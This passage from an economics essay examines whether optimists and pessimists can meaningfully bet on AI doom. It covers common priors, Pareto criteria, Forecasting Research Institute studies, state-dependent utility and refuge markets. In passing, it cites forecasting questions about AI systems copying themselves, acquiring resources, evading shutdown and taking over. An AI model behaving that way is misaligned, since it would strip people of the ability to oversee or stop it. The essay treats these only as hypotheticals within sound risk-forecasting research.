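The readers could keep their different priors if they also disagreed about where those priors came from, as the title of Hanson's paper suggests. The pessimist might say that the optimist is confident because they work in the industry, and the optimist might say that the pessimist's fear comes from science fiction. Besides discrediting the other's prior, each must believe that their own would have been different if the facts about AI had been different. If one of them believes this because they know more about computers, they can explain what they know, and then the two are back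 to exchanging information.

They could also reject pre-rationality. Nobody ever had a pre-prior, and someone who thinks probabilities are personal may see no reason to match a real prior to an imaginary earlier one. The pessimist can then say, "I give doom a 40% chance, but if I'd been born more cheerful I would have said 2%, and AI would be just as dangerous." This position is consistent, but it is awkward to hold while betting money on the 40%.

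Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, ask whether people meet the standards they apply to others, and set aside the question of which priors are rational. They call a disagreement honest if each person respects the other's abilities and accepts that the other is stating their best estimate of the truth. They suspect that most disagreements come from random influences on belief combined with self-favouring priors, meaning that each person assumes they reason better than other people. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People disapprove of others favouring themselves in this way, so Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, although the people involved usually don't realise this because they deceive themselves.

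Their review of the theory includes a test the two readers could try. If honest people share a prior, neither can predict whether the other's next estimate will be higher or lower than the one they just gave themselves. So when the pessimist says "40%", their best guess at the optimist's next estimate should also be 40%. If the pessimist is sure it will be at most 5%, the two don't share a prior, or at least one of them isn't listening properly.

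The pessimist may still be the better judge. Cowen and Hanson imagine John and Mary, who each glimpse a car speeding away. If Mary has good eyesight and John is nearsighted, both should give Mary's impression more weight. If they don't know who sees better, they can look for evidence, such as which of them wears glasses. The two readers could similarly compare what each predicted about AI five years ago.

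These arguments are good reasons for the readers to bring their estimates closer together, but the estimates don't have to become equal. If each reader moves a quarter of the way towards the other, they end up at 30.5% and 11.5%, and can still bet at 20 cents. The bet becomes unacceptable to one of them only if they meet in the middle or one fully adopts the other's estimate. Even if every difference in priors is a mistake, two people who keep making it will still accept the bet.

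### Does the bet make anyone better off?

At 20 cents, with their original numbers, the pessimist expects to gain 20 cents and the optimist 18. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and they usually count a voluntary trade as one. Gilboa and colleagues argue that a bet like this shouldn't count as one.

They compare the bet with a swap of fruit. If one person prefers apples and the other bananas, both can be better off after the swap, and neither is mistaken. But the two readers think the bet is a good idea only because they disagree about the facts. The chance of doom can't be both 40% and 2%, so at least one of them is wrong.

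Gilboa and colleagues therefore add a condition. A trade No-Betting-Pareto dominates not trading if

- everyone involved prefers the trade, given their own beliefs, and
- there is some single belief that would make everyone involved prefer it if they all held it.

The bet on doom fails the second condition because, as with the bridge contract, no single probability lets both sides expect a profit.

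A trade between people who disagree can still pass the test. In one example, a computer scientist needs $1 million for a start-up that would make $10 million if it succeeded. She gives it a 90% chance but won't risk her own money. An investor gives it only 30% but puts up the million in return for half the profit. Both would expect to gain if they shared any probability above one in six, since she has nothing to lose, so the deal's appeal doesn't depend on their disagreement. By the same reasoning, an AI lab employee's sale of some shares to spread risk can pass the test even if the buyer is more optimistic about the company.

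Gilboa and colleagues also prove that the second condition is equivalent to a test that uses no probabilities. A trade passes if, for every choice of weights on the people involved, their weighted gains in utility add up to a positive total in at least one state. When two people value each dollar equally, a bet between them fails because, with equal weights, one's gain cancels the other's loss in every state.

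The 2012 version of *No-Betting Pareto Dominance* retells a higher-stakes example. Two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each is 90% sure that he will kill the other, and would leave town if he thought his own chance of dying was above 20%. Both prefer to fight, so under the usual Pareto criterion, society should approve. But if they agreed on the probabilities, at least one would want to call off the duel.

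The economists Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong give the example of a bet about a pillow. Two friends disagree about whether its filling is natural or artificial, and they can find out only by cutting it open. Suppose each is 90% sure of being right, they bet $100, and they split the $50 cost of a new pillow. Each then expects to gain 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 − $25 = $55, but together they are certain to lose the $50 they spend on the new pillow.

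Their belief-neutral criterion is for a judge who doesn't know which friend is right. In its simplest form, the judge calculates the total welfare of everyone involved under each party's belief and under every weighted average of those beliefs. If the bet lowers the total in every case, it is inefficient whoever is right. The pillow bet lowers it in every case because it destroys a pillow and otherwise only moves money from one friend to the other.

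A bet on doom can waste money even though it doesn't destroy a pillow. If the stakes are locked up for ten years, as in the bridge example, the two sides together give up 34 cents of interest on each dollar. People who dislike risk also lose when they trade a guaranteed sum for a gamble. If neither side minds risk and there are no costs such as lost interest, the bet only moves money between them and leaves the total unchanged.

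When a bet fails their test, Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that it can't be called an improvement. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong go further and can rank not betting above betting, even though both parties want to bet. Gilboa and colleagues also object to considering only beliefs between those of the parties, because everyone involved might be wrong. The true chance of doom could be 70%, for example, which is outside the range from 2% to 40%. This objection doesn't affect the pillow bet or the lost interest, because those losses are certain whatever the chance of doom.

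Some economists want governments to act on such worries. Gilboa and colleagues mention a proposal by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl to make new financial products need approval from an agency, much as drugs need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

### What other people might learn

Both criteria cover only the people who make the bet, but others can learn from it. If a hotel chain were about to order ten thousand identical pillows, it might gladly pay $50 to see inside one. A bet on AI could be worth making for the same reason if voters or governments learned something new from it.

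A bet can at least show them how strongly someone believes a claim. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, whom Morris quotes, thought offering people bets was a fundamentally sound way to measure their beliefs, though he warned that the offer might change their minds. People who bet also have to name an event, a deadline and a price, so they can't give vague estimates like Amodei's. The economist Alex Tabarrok has called a bet "a tax on bullshit", because people who exaggerate have to pay for it.

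When traders start with different beliefs, a bet is weaker evidence about whether the claim is true. *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* finds that in zero-sum trade between people with different priors, who buys and who sells depends on their disagreements, not their private information. So if a laboratory insider buys the doom contract from a sceptic, that doesn't prove the laboratory has had bad news, because the insider may have been more pessimistic all along.

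Settling the bet may not do much to show who was right, either. If doom happens, nobody will be left to learn from it. Suppose instead that the deadline passes without doom, and that an onlooker had thought the two readers equally likely to be right. The onlooker should then give the optimist only a 62% chance of having been right, because the pessimist also thought survival was more likely than not. If the pessimist had put the chance of doom at 95%, survival would be far stronger evidence, and the onlooker should give the optimist a 95% chance of having been right.

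A bet can help show whether people mean what they say, provided the winner can spend the winnings. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of doom at 40% but won't pay 5 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if doom happens. That refusal would cast doubt on the 40% if the dollar kept its value, but it is sensible if doom would make the dollar worthless.

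## What lies behind the disagreement over AI doom

A bet on doom needs a pessimist and an optimist who still disagree after hearing each other out. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice set up long discussions between pessimists and optimists and recorded their probabilities of doom before and after. The gap hardly closed either time. The two sides also agreed on much of what AI would do in the next few years, so early events may do little to show who is right.

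### The persuasion tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years away. They explained their forecasts to each other and could earn bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say.

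The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

The discussions had weaknesses. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen users, most of them anonymous. Another had wanted calls instead of written comments. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

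Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear war and engineered diseases, which suggests that people differ in more than their information about AI. Worrying evidence about AI alone would give someone little reason to worry more about nuclear weapons, unless they expected AI to make those weapons more dangerous. A generally gloomy or cheerful outlook would explain the pattern more simply.

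### Eight weeks of closer discussion

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group whose members had more contact with each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why and to identify evidence that would change their minds. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned people, who were AI safety researchers and generalists with a knowledge of AI.

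The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read the case for worrying about AI and could question specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views.

They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. This definition is close to the sense of doom that matters for a trade.

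| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments probably explain only part of the fall.

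Even the most worried sceptic's final estimate was lower than that of the least worried concerned participant. If the winner could collect, any sceptic could have sold any concerned participant the one-dollar contract for between 2 and 2.4 cents, and both would have expected to gain. The median members of the two groups could have agreed on any price from 0.12 to 20 cents. But the institute had chosen people whose views were far apart, so we can't infer from this how common such pairs are.

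Small changes of mind are normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them, on many subjects, whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### How much the next few years could settle

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 events that might change people's minds if they happened by 2030, and tested 33 of them as forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues could then calculate how far apart two people's estimates of catastrophe would be, on average, once they knew whether the event had happened.

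The question that did most to bring the sides together was whether METR, or a similar organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer would reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

A simple calculation helps explain why such questions do so little to narrow the disagreement. A person's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose a pessimist at 40% and an optimist at 2% both give "yes" a 50% chance. A yes would move them to 45% and 3%, and a no to 35% and 1%. The gap would be 42 points after a yes and 34 after a no, which averages to 38, the same as it is now.

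The average gap can shrink only if they also disagree about how likely each answer is. Suppose the pessimist gives "yes" an 80% chance, and would put the chance of doom at 45% after a yes or 20% after a no. The optimist gives "yes" a 20% chance, and would put the chance of doom at 6% after a yes or 1% after a no. The gap would then be 39 points after a yes and 19 after a no. An onlooker who thought both answers equally likely would expect a gap of 29 points, down from 38 now. So if a question can be expected to narrow the gap between two people, they could also bet on its answer before any catastrophe.

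Sceptics with very low estimates also can't expect to raise them much. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently believe they have more than a 10% chance of learning something that will raise their estimate above 1%. Most of the narrowing therefore has to come from the concerned side becoming less worried.

The 5% figure is for a single question. Several surprising events together could matter much more, but Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how participants would respond to a combination. Many of the best questions also mattered mainly to one side. Sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of an AI actually seeking power, while concerned participants cared more about progress in alignment research. Near-term economic effects and most advances in AI's abilities would have given either side little information.

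Much of the disagreement was about how soon things would go wrong, and the two sides were closer on some longer-term questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, compared with 40% for the concerned group. But the sceptics' median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

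These dates rested on different starting assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than sceptics did.

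### What the institute has found since

By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated AI. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. People with better short-term records were neither more nor less worried about extinction.

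The groups have since moved closer on how much AI will change the world. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, repeating a question from nine months earlier. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them more than halved. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also reports similar median dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, for AI that can do nearly all office work better than most professionals.

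The superforecasters are now slightly more worried than the experts about smaller disasters. They see a 70% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

This doesn't mean the two sides of the 2023 project now agree about doom. The panel's experts include economists and industry leaders, and many of them would not have belonged to the concerned group. They also disagree with each other. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that this disagreement made up about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest.

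The panel did find one near-term development that could change many minds. The median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, but a 10% chance if AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Such progress would be much more dramatic than most of the developments the 2023 participants considered.

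### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Some sceptics may be unworried because they have never come across the arguments for worrying. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. The experts' answers fell into two clusters: some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and others saw it as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself.

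Many respondents didn't know basic AI safety terms. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

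Field also had respondents read a short passage, either a warning about the dangers of AI or other technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Their views barely changed, whichever passage they read. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the 2023 project spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their minds either. Unfamiliarity may explain why many experts pay little attention to doom, but it can't explain why those sceptics remained unconvinced.

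### Where the arguments diverge

In *Why They Disagree* (December 2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for exactly where the arguments of AI optimists and pessimists diverge. They used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, including those of guests who had never debated each other.

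They found 7,526 pairs of arguments with incompatible conclusions and traced each conflict to its roots, the disagreements that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. On average, 40% of the roots were about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, and 19% were about present facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises in the arguments. Only 11% were about values.

LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks safe AI systems could contain dangerous ones. Yampolskiy expects AI systems that rewrite themselves, and thinks humanity might be unable to recover from the first serious failure.

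This pattern makes it less likely that the disagreement comes mainly from one side knowing facts the other doesn't. But Koçak and colleagues analysed only the reasoning podcast guests expressed. Guests seldom reveal confidential test results, and the reasons they give in public may not be the ones that convinced them.

### How to tell the explanations apart

People who keep disagreeing after a long discussion may have different priors or weigh the same evidence differently. They may also have misunderstood or distrusted each other, or been unwilling to give up a belief they liked. Different priors can support a lasting bet, but a bet based on a misunderstanding may last only until someone clears it up. Someone who holds a belief for comfort or status may not bet on it at all.

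Researchers could separate different priors from different ways of weighing evidence by asking both sides about a test before anyone runs it. Each side would estimate how likely a bad result would be if doom were coming and how likely if it weren't. If both sides say it would be three times as likely with doom coming, a bad result should triple each side's odds of doom, moving the pessimist from 40% to 67% and the optimist from 2% to about 6%. If they give different answers, they also disagree about how to read the evidence.

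Cotra (2026) argues in *Science and speculation* that people will never agree on subtle questions about priors, but that science can build up enough evidence to overwhelm their differences. At the end of the 2023 project, the median concerned participant's odds of catastrophe were about 200 times the median sceptic's. To bring that sceptic up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if catastrophe were coming as if it weren't.

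Misunderstanding is hard to rule out as a cause of the disagreement. Both sides in the 2023 project could list the other's best arguments, but Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. In the earlier tournament, the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Researchers could test for misunderstanding by asking people to predict the other side's answers to questions they hadn't discussed. If the people who learned to do this well also moved towards the other side, misunderstanding was probably a cause of their disagreement.

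Researchers could test for distrust by attributing the same evidence to different sources and checking whether its effect changes. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* used this method. Conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they thought they were talking to a human. A similar experiment could attribute the same safety test to Anthropic for some readers and to a known sceptic for others. Trust may well matter, because both sides in the 2023 project said they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds.

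Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no outcome would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This pattern could reflect motivated belief or a sincere expectation that AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable than people.

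The 2023 forecasts allow a better test, because participants said in advance how particular events by 2030 would change their estimates. If their estimates change as they said they would, after allowing for other news, they probably started from different beliefs and are following the evidence. If a sceptic said that an AI evading shutdown would be alarming, and then dismisses it when it happens, motivated belief becomes more likely. The same goes for a concerned participant who finds new reasons to worry when the expected dangers don't appear.

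## Bets whose winner could not collect

In the 2023 project, any sceptic could have sold any concerned participant a contract paying one dollar if doom occurred, for 2 to 2.4 cents, provided the winner could spend the money. If the winner couldn't spend it, there would be no price they could agree on. When doom would make money worthless to everyone, two people who disagree only about the chance of doom can't both expect to profit from a contract settled on a single date, however it is designed.

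### Why the chance of doom cancels out

Suppose two people sign a contract today and all the money, including the price, changes hands on a single later date. Let d be one person's probability of doom by then. If doom doesn't happen, the contract has n possible outcomes. In outcome i, this person gains x<sub>i</sub> dollars (negative for a loss). Let c<sub>i</sub> be the probability this person gives to outcome i, given that doom doesn't happen.

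1. The person's overall probability of outcome i is (1 − d) × c<sub>i</sub>.
2. Under doom the contract may award any sum at all, but the sum is worth nothing, so it adds nothing to the expected gain.
3. The expected gain in usable money is therefore (1 − d) × (c<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + c<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>).
4. The person accepts if this is above zero. Since 1 − d is a positive number, we can divide by it, which leaves c<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + c<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub> > 0.

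Which contracts a person accepts depends only on what they believe will happen if the world survives, not on how likely they think doom is. Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, and LeCun, who puts it under 0.01%, would accept and refuse the same contracts if they agreed about what happens in a world that survives. The only exception is someone completely certain of doom, who has no reason to care about any contract.

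If two people have the same beliefs conditional on survival, at most one of them will want a given zero-sum bet, because whenever one expects to gain from it, the other expects to lose. Risk aversion doesn't change this unless one of them has some other risk to hedge, in which case they are trading on that risk rather than on doom.

When doom makes dollars worthless, people can find an agreeable bet only if their beliefs conditional on survival differ. This is consistent with the theorem that people without a common prior can always find an agreeable bet when the number of states is finite, because the theorem assumes that a dollar is worth as much in one state as in another.

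Suppose an optimist who gives doom a 1% chance offers to sell a contract that pays one dollar if doom happens to a pessimist who gives it 50%. The pessimist would lose the purchase price if doom didn't happen, and couldn't spend the dollar if it did. Even at 1 cent, the pessimist's expected loss is half a cent, so the pessimist refuses every price above zero.

Reversing the contract, so that it pays a dollar if the world survives, creates the opposite problem. The price is due on the settlement date, so the buyer gives up usable money only if the world survives, in which case the contract pays. Both the pessimist and the optimist would therefore buy at 99.9 cents, and neither would sell. If money kept its value even when the world ended, the pessimist would pay at most 50 cents and the optimist at most 99.

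A commenter in the forum discussion *When people ask for your P(doom)* makes the same point about a car accident. Someone who thinks they have a 20% chance of dying in one, and doesn't care what happens to their wealth after their death, shouldn't pay $10 for a contract that pays $100 if they die that way. Anyone who inferred their estimate from this refusal would conclude that it was close to 0%.

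The cancellation also applies to contracts that don't mention doom. Suppose a contract costs 25 cents and pays a dollar if a bridge opens on time, and both people give the bridge a 30% chance of opening on time if the world survives.

| | Bridge opens | Bridge stays shut | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist's probabilities | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Optimist's probabilities | 29.7% | 69.3% | 1% |
| Buyer's usable gain | +75 cents | −25 cents | 0 |

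The pessimist expects to gain 2.5 cents from buying and the optimist expects to gain 4.95 cents. Dividing each gain by that person's probability of survival gives 5 cents for both, so they both want to buy. If the pessimist gave the bridge 40% conditional on survival, they could trade at any price between 30 and 40 cents, but they would be betting on the bridge, not on doom. The same is true of proxy events, even those people closely associate with doom.

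The two expected gains do differ in size, which matters if anything happens before the settlement date. If signing the contract took 3 cents' worth of trouble today, the optimist would still think it worthwhile and the pessimist wouldn't. The cancellation doesn't apply to money paid today either, so the optimist prepays the pessimist in the bets that Caplan describes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*.

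### A low probability or a low value

Economists call utility state-dependent when the benefit of a sum of money depends on the state of the world as well as the amount. The shopkeeper who needed money more if the bridge stayed shut was a mild case, and doom is an extreme one.

To cover the cases in between, let v be what a dollar is worth under doom, compared with a dollar if the world survives. At a price of π, the buyer of the one-dollar doom contract expects to gain if

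d × v × (1 − π) > (1 − d) × π,

so the highest price worth paying is

π = dv / (dv + 1 − d).

This price equals the buyer's probability of doom if money keeps its full value (v = 1), and it is zero if money becomes worthless (v = 0). For any d below 100%, the price depends on both d and v, so people with very different probabilities of doom can arrive at the same price. An optimist at 1% for whom money would keep its full value would pay up to 1 cent. A pessimist at 50% would also pay up to 1 cent if a dollar under doom would be worth only 1/99 of a normal dollar to them. At any other price, both would take the same side of the bet, so nobody could tell them apart by offering them bets on doom.

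In 1990, the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld proved this in general. Suppose a person's choices among gambles fit some set of probabilities and some set of values for the prizes in each state. If we divide the probability of one state by ten and multiply the value of every prize in that state by ten, each gamble's expected benefit stays the same. The probabilities no longer add up to 100%, but we can fix that by multiplying them all by the same number, which doesn't change which gamble comes out ahead. Any other probabilities will fit the same choices, as long as they give zero to the same states and we adjust the values to match. We can single out one set of probabilities only by assuming that prizes are worth the same in every state, and we can't check that assumption from the person's bets.

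This can happen with ordinary money. In the same forum discussion, the commenter considers someone who bets in dollars but mostly buys things priced in euros. Suppose this person will pay at most $30 today for a contract that pays $100 if the dollar loses half its value. The $100 would then buy only what $50 buys now, so the person must think the chance is 60%, not the 30% that the price suggests.

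Markets have the same limitation. Nau and McCardle (1991) describe the observable quantities in an economy as products of probabilities and marginal utilities. A doom contract trading at a hundredth of a cent would be compatible with any average probability of doom above zero, because traders could put any value on a dollar at the end of the world.

Philosophers disagree about how to separate a bettor's beliefs from how much the payoff is worth to them in each outcome. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) distinguishes four kinds of this state-dependence and sets out a strategy for identifying beliefs despite them, but the strategy relies on preferences that people's choices don't reveal. One example is whether a person would rather have $100 in a world that survives or $1,000 in one that doesn't, since nobody gets to choose between those. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli,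 2019) rejects the view, held in much of the literature, that the problem can be solved only if the person can influence the outcome, as an alignment researcher might hope to. Someone who wants to know a pessimist's probability of doom will probably still have to ask for it.

### When betting changes the odds

Bets can also misrepresent beliefs because betting on an event, or being offered the bet, can change how likely the event seems. Someone who is confident of falling asleep tonight may lie awake all night if they bet on it. Rabinowicz and Eriksson collect such cases in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (2014). In their view, a sensible bettor considers how likely the event would be if they bet on it, given that they had the opportunity to bet, rather than its present probability. Their longer paper, *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees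 of belief* (2013), explains that the two probabilities are the same if the bet has no effect on the event and the opportunity to bet is no evidence about it.

A $100 bet between two private citizens won't affect whether AI kills everyone, and the offer is evidence only if it comes from someone who may know more, like the laboratory insider. Interference is a bigger problem when bettors have power over the outcome. An executive who bets that their own company will release no new model this year can hold the model back, and will if the prize is worth more to them than the release. Whether they take the bet therefore depends on how many dollars they could win, and we can learn little from the odds about what they believed beforehand. A large enough prize might even tempt someone to cause a lesser catastrophe.

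The paper's "Forgery" example, from the philosophers Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb, comes much closer to doom. Someone will flip a fair coin, and you know that if it lands heads, all the money in the bet will turn out to be fake. You still give heads a 50% chance, and neither the offer nor your answer affects the coin. But you won't bet on heads at even odds, because you could win only fake money. The doom contract has the same structure, except that the end of the world, rather than forgery, makes the winnings worthless.

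### Catastrophes that leave money some value

Money only has to keep a small part of its value for a trade to become possible again. If a dollar under doom were worth 10 cents to both sides, then by the formula the pessimist at 50% would pay up to 9.1 cents, and the optimist at 1% would sell for anything above 0.1 cents. The catastrophes people have in mind when they give a p(doom) differ a good deal in how much value money would keep and in whether anyone would be around to pay.

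| Catastrophe | Value of money to the winner | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | None | Nobody |
| Slow catastrophe with months left to spend | Some at first, less as people stop working | An exchange that already holds the stakes |
| Collapse with survivors | Little for cash, a lot for food and shelter | Someone nearby who has stored goods |
| Humans lose control, but markets still run | Higher or lower than today | Owners of assets that the machines let them keep |
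| The bettor dies, but an heir or a cause survives | As much as the bettor cares about the heir or cause | An insurer or an exchange, as usual |

With a slow catastrophe, the contract has to settle before people die, so somebody has to declare in advance that humanity is doomed. An optimist who has just lost the bet has every reason to dispute that declaration. A promise to pay isn't enough either, because a loser with three months to live has no reputation to protect and little fear of a lawsuit. Even if an exchange held the stakes, the winner would be trying to spend the money while everyone else was quitting their jobs and spending their savings. I would expect high prices for things like holidays in the first weeks, so the winnings would buy less.

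A collapse could make money nearly worthless even if many people survived. Hanson (2007) argues in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* that a productive society depends on many kinds of carefully matched capital, so a large disruption can reduce productivity by more than its size would suggest. A dollar is a claim on what other people produce. If they produce almost nothing, a contract payable in tinned food is worth more than one payable in dollars, provided the winner can get to the food.

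Growiec and Prettner count human disempowerment as doom, but someone who bet on it could still use the winnings if people could still use money. The payout might even be worth more than usual, for example to someone whose wages have disappeared because machines do all the work. If a dollar were worth twice as much in that world, a pessimist who gave disempowerment a 50% chance would pay up to 67 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it happens. If everyone were rich and a dollar were worth less, the same pessimist would pay less than 50 cents.

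Many people's p(doom) covers both extinction and disempowerment. Suppose a pessimist's 50% consists of a 40% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of disempowerment, and a dollar would be worth as much after disempowerment as it is now. The pessimist can ignore the 40% when pricing a bet, because no payment matters after extinction. Disempowerment makes up a sixth of the remaining 60%, so a contract that pays a dollar in either case is worth about 17 cents to the pessimist. Someone whose 50% was all disempowerment would pay 50 cents.

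People buy life insurance, which pays only after they die, for the sake of their heirs. Extinction would leave no heirs, and no charity staff to spend a bequest. But if one bettor expects to die in a catastrophe that others survive, the two sides may value the payout differently. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the catastrophe happens. The optimist, who puts the risk at 1%, owns a well-stocked shelter and could make full use of the winnings. The pessimist, who puts it at 50%, expects to be dead and cares about nobody who would survive. The optimist will pay up to 1 cent for the contract, and the pessimist will sell it at any price above zero. The pessimist therefore ends up betting against the catastrophe despite thinking it more likely. The forum commenter says such a trade in effect makes the other bettor one's heir.

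### Tickets to a refuge

Hanson's *Refuge Markets*, written after a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, proposes giving the winner something useful, a place in a refuge. The refuge might be in a mine with years of food and power, and forty expert hunter-gatherers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs would live there at all times. A ticket would give its holder one of the amateurs' places for a particular period. People would buy tickets years ahead and trade them in subsidised markets, and the price would rise as they came to expect a disaster in that period.

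Ticket prices would also move with interest rates and general wealth. *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson's later version, therefore pairs each refuge with an equally spartan resort that offers little protection. The resort could be a cheap hotel near an airport, with the refuge dug below it. The disaster indicator is how many resort tickets people will trade for one refuge ticket. Hanson cites a $2 million shelter that could hold 36 people for four years, or less than $14,000 per person per year. Ticket sales wouldn't cover the full cost, so someone would have to subsidize the project for the information it provides and for humanity's better chance of survival.

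The ticket avoids the problem of money becoming worthless, but its price still depends on both the chance of disaster and how much the buyer values survival. Suppose a buyer sees a 1% chance of a disaster during the stay, thinks the refuge would raise their chance of surviving it by 50 percentage points, and values survival at $1 million. They should pay $5,000 more for the refuge than for the resort. Someone who expects the same benefit from the refuge, but sees a 0.1% chance of disaster and values survival at $10 million, should pay the same premium. Comparing the prices they would pay for the refuge and the resort can't distinguish these two buyers, because they also differ in how much they would want to live in the world outside when the doors opened.

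Hanson's tickets are better suited to comparisons. One ticket could be valid only if a government had adopted some policy, such as a geo-engineering programme, by a certain date, and another only if it hadn't. If the refuge's premium were lower with the policy than without it, that would suggest traders think the policy makes disaster less likely, whatever value they put on survival. One commenter on the original proposal objected that those in power would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. In the later version, Hanson considers the similar risk that the refuge's administrators might turn away people with valid tickets. He argues that prices remain useful as long as the refuge has a substantial chance of honouring its tickets, and that the comparison misleads only if traders expect this chance to depend on the policy.

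A sealed refuge might protect its residents from a disease that someone engineered with an AI's help, but it offers much less protection from a superintelligence that is trying to kill everyone and can find the refuge. A buyer who expects that second kind of doom will pay nothing extra for the refuge. So if traders stopped worrying about engineered diseases and started worrying about an AI takeover, the disaster indicator could fall while their p(doom) rose.

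### The end-of-the-world trade

Banks have bought and sold insurance against something close to the end of the financial system. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie called this the end-of-the-world trade in the London Review of Books in May 2008. The contracts were based on indices of 125 large companies with good credit ratings. The buyer paid a yearly fee, and the seller had to pay out if defaults reached the safest slice of the debt. About a third of such companies in Europe, or half of them in North America, would have had to go bankrupt for that to happen, and the only causes one banker could think of were an asteroid strike and "a revolutionary Marxist government in Washington".

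Insuring $10 million normally cost $2,000 to $3,000 a year. If we treat the insurance as a simple bet, that price implies a 0.02% to 0.03% chance of a payout each year. By November 2007 the price had risen tenfold.

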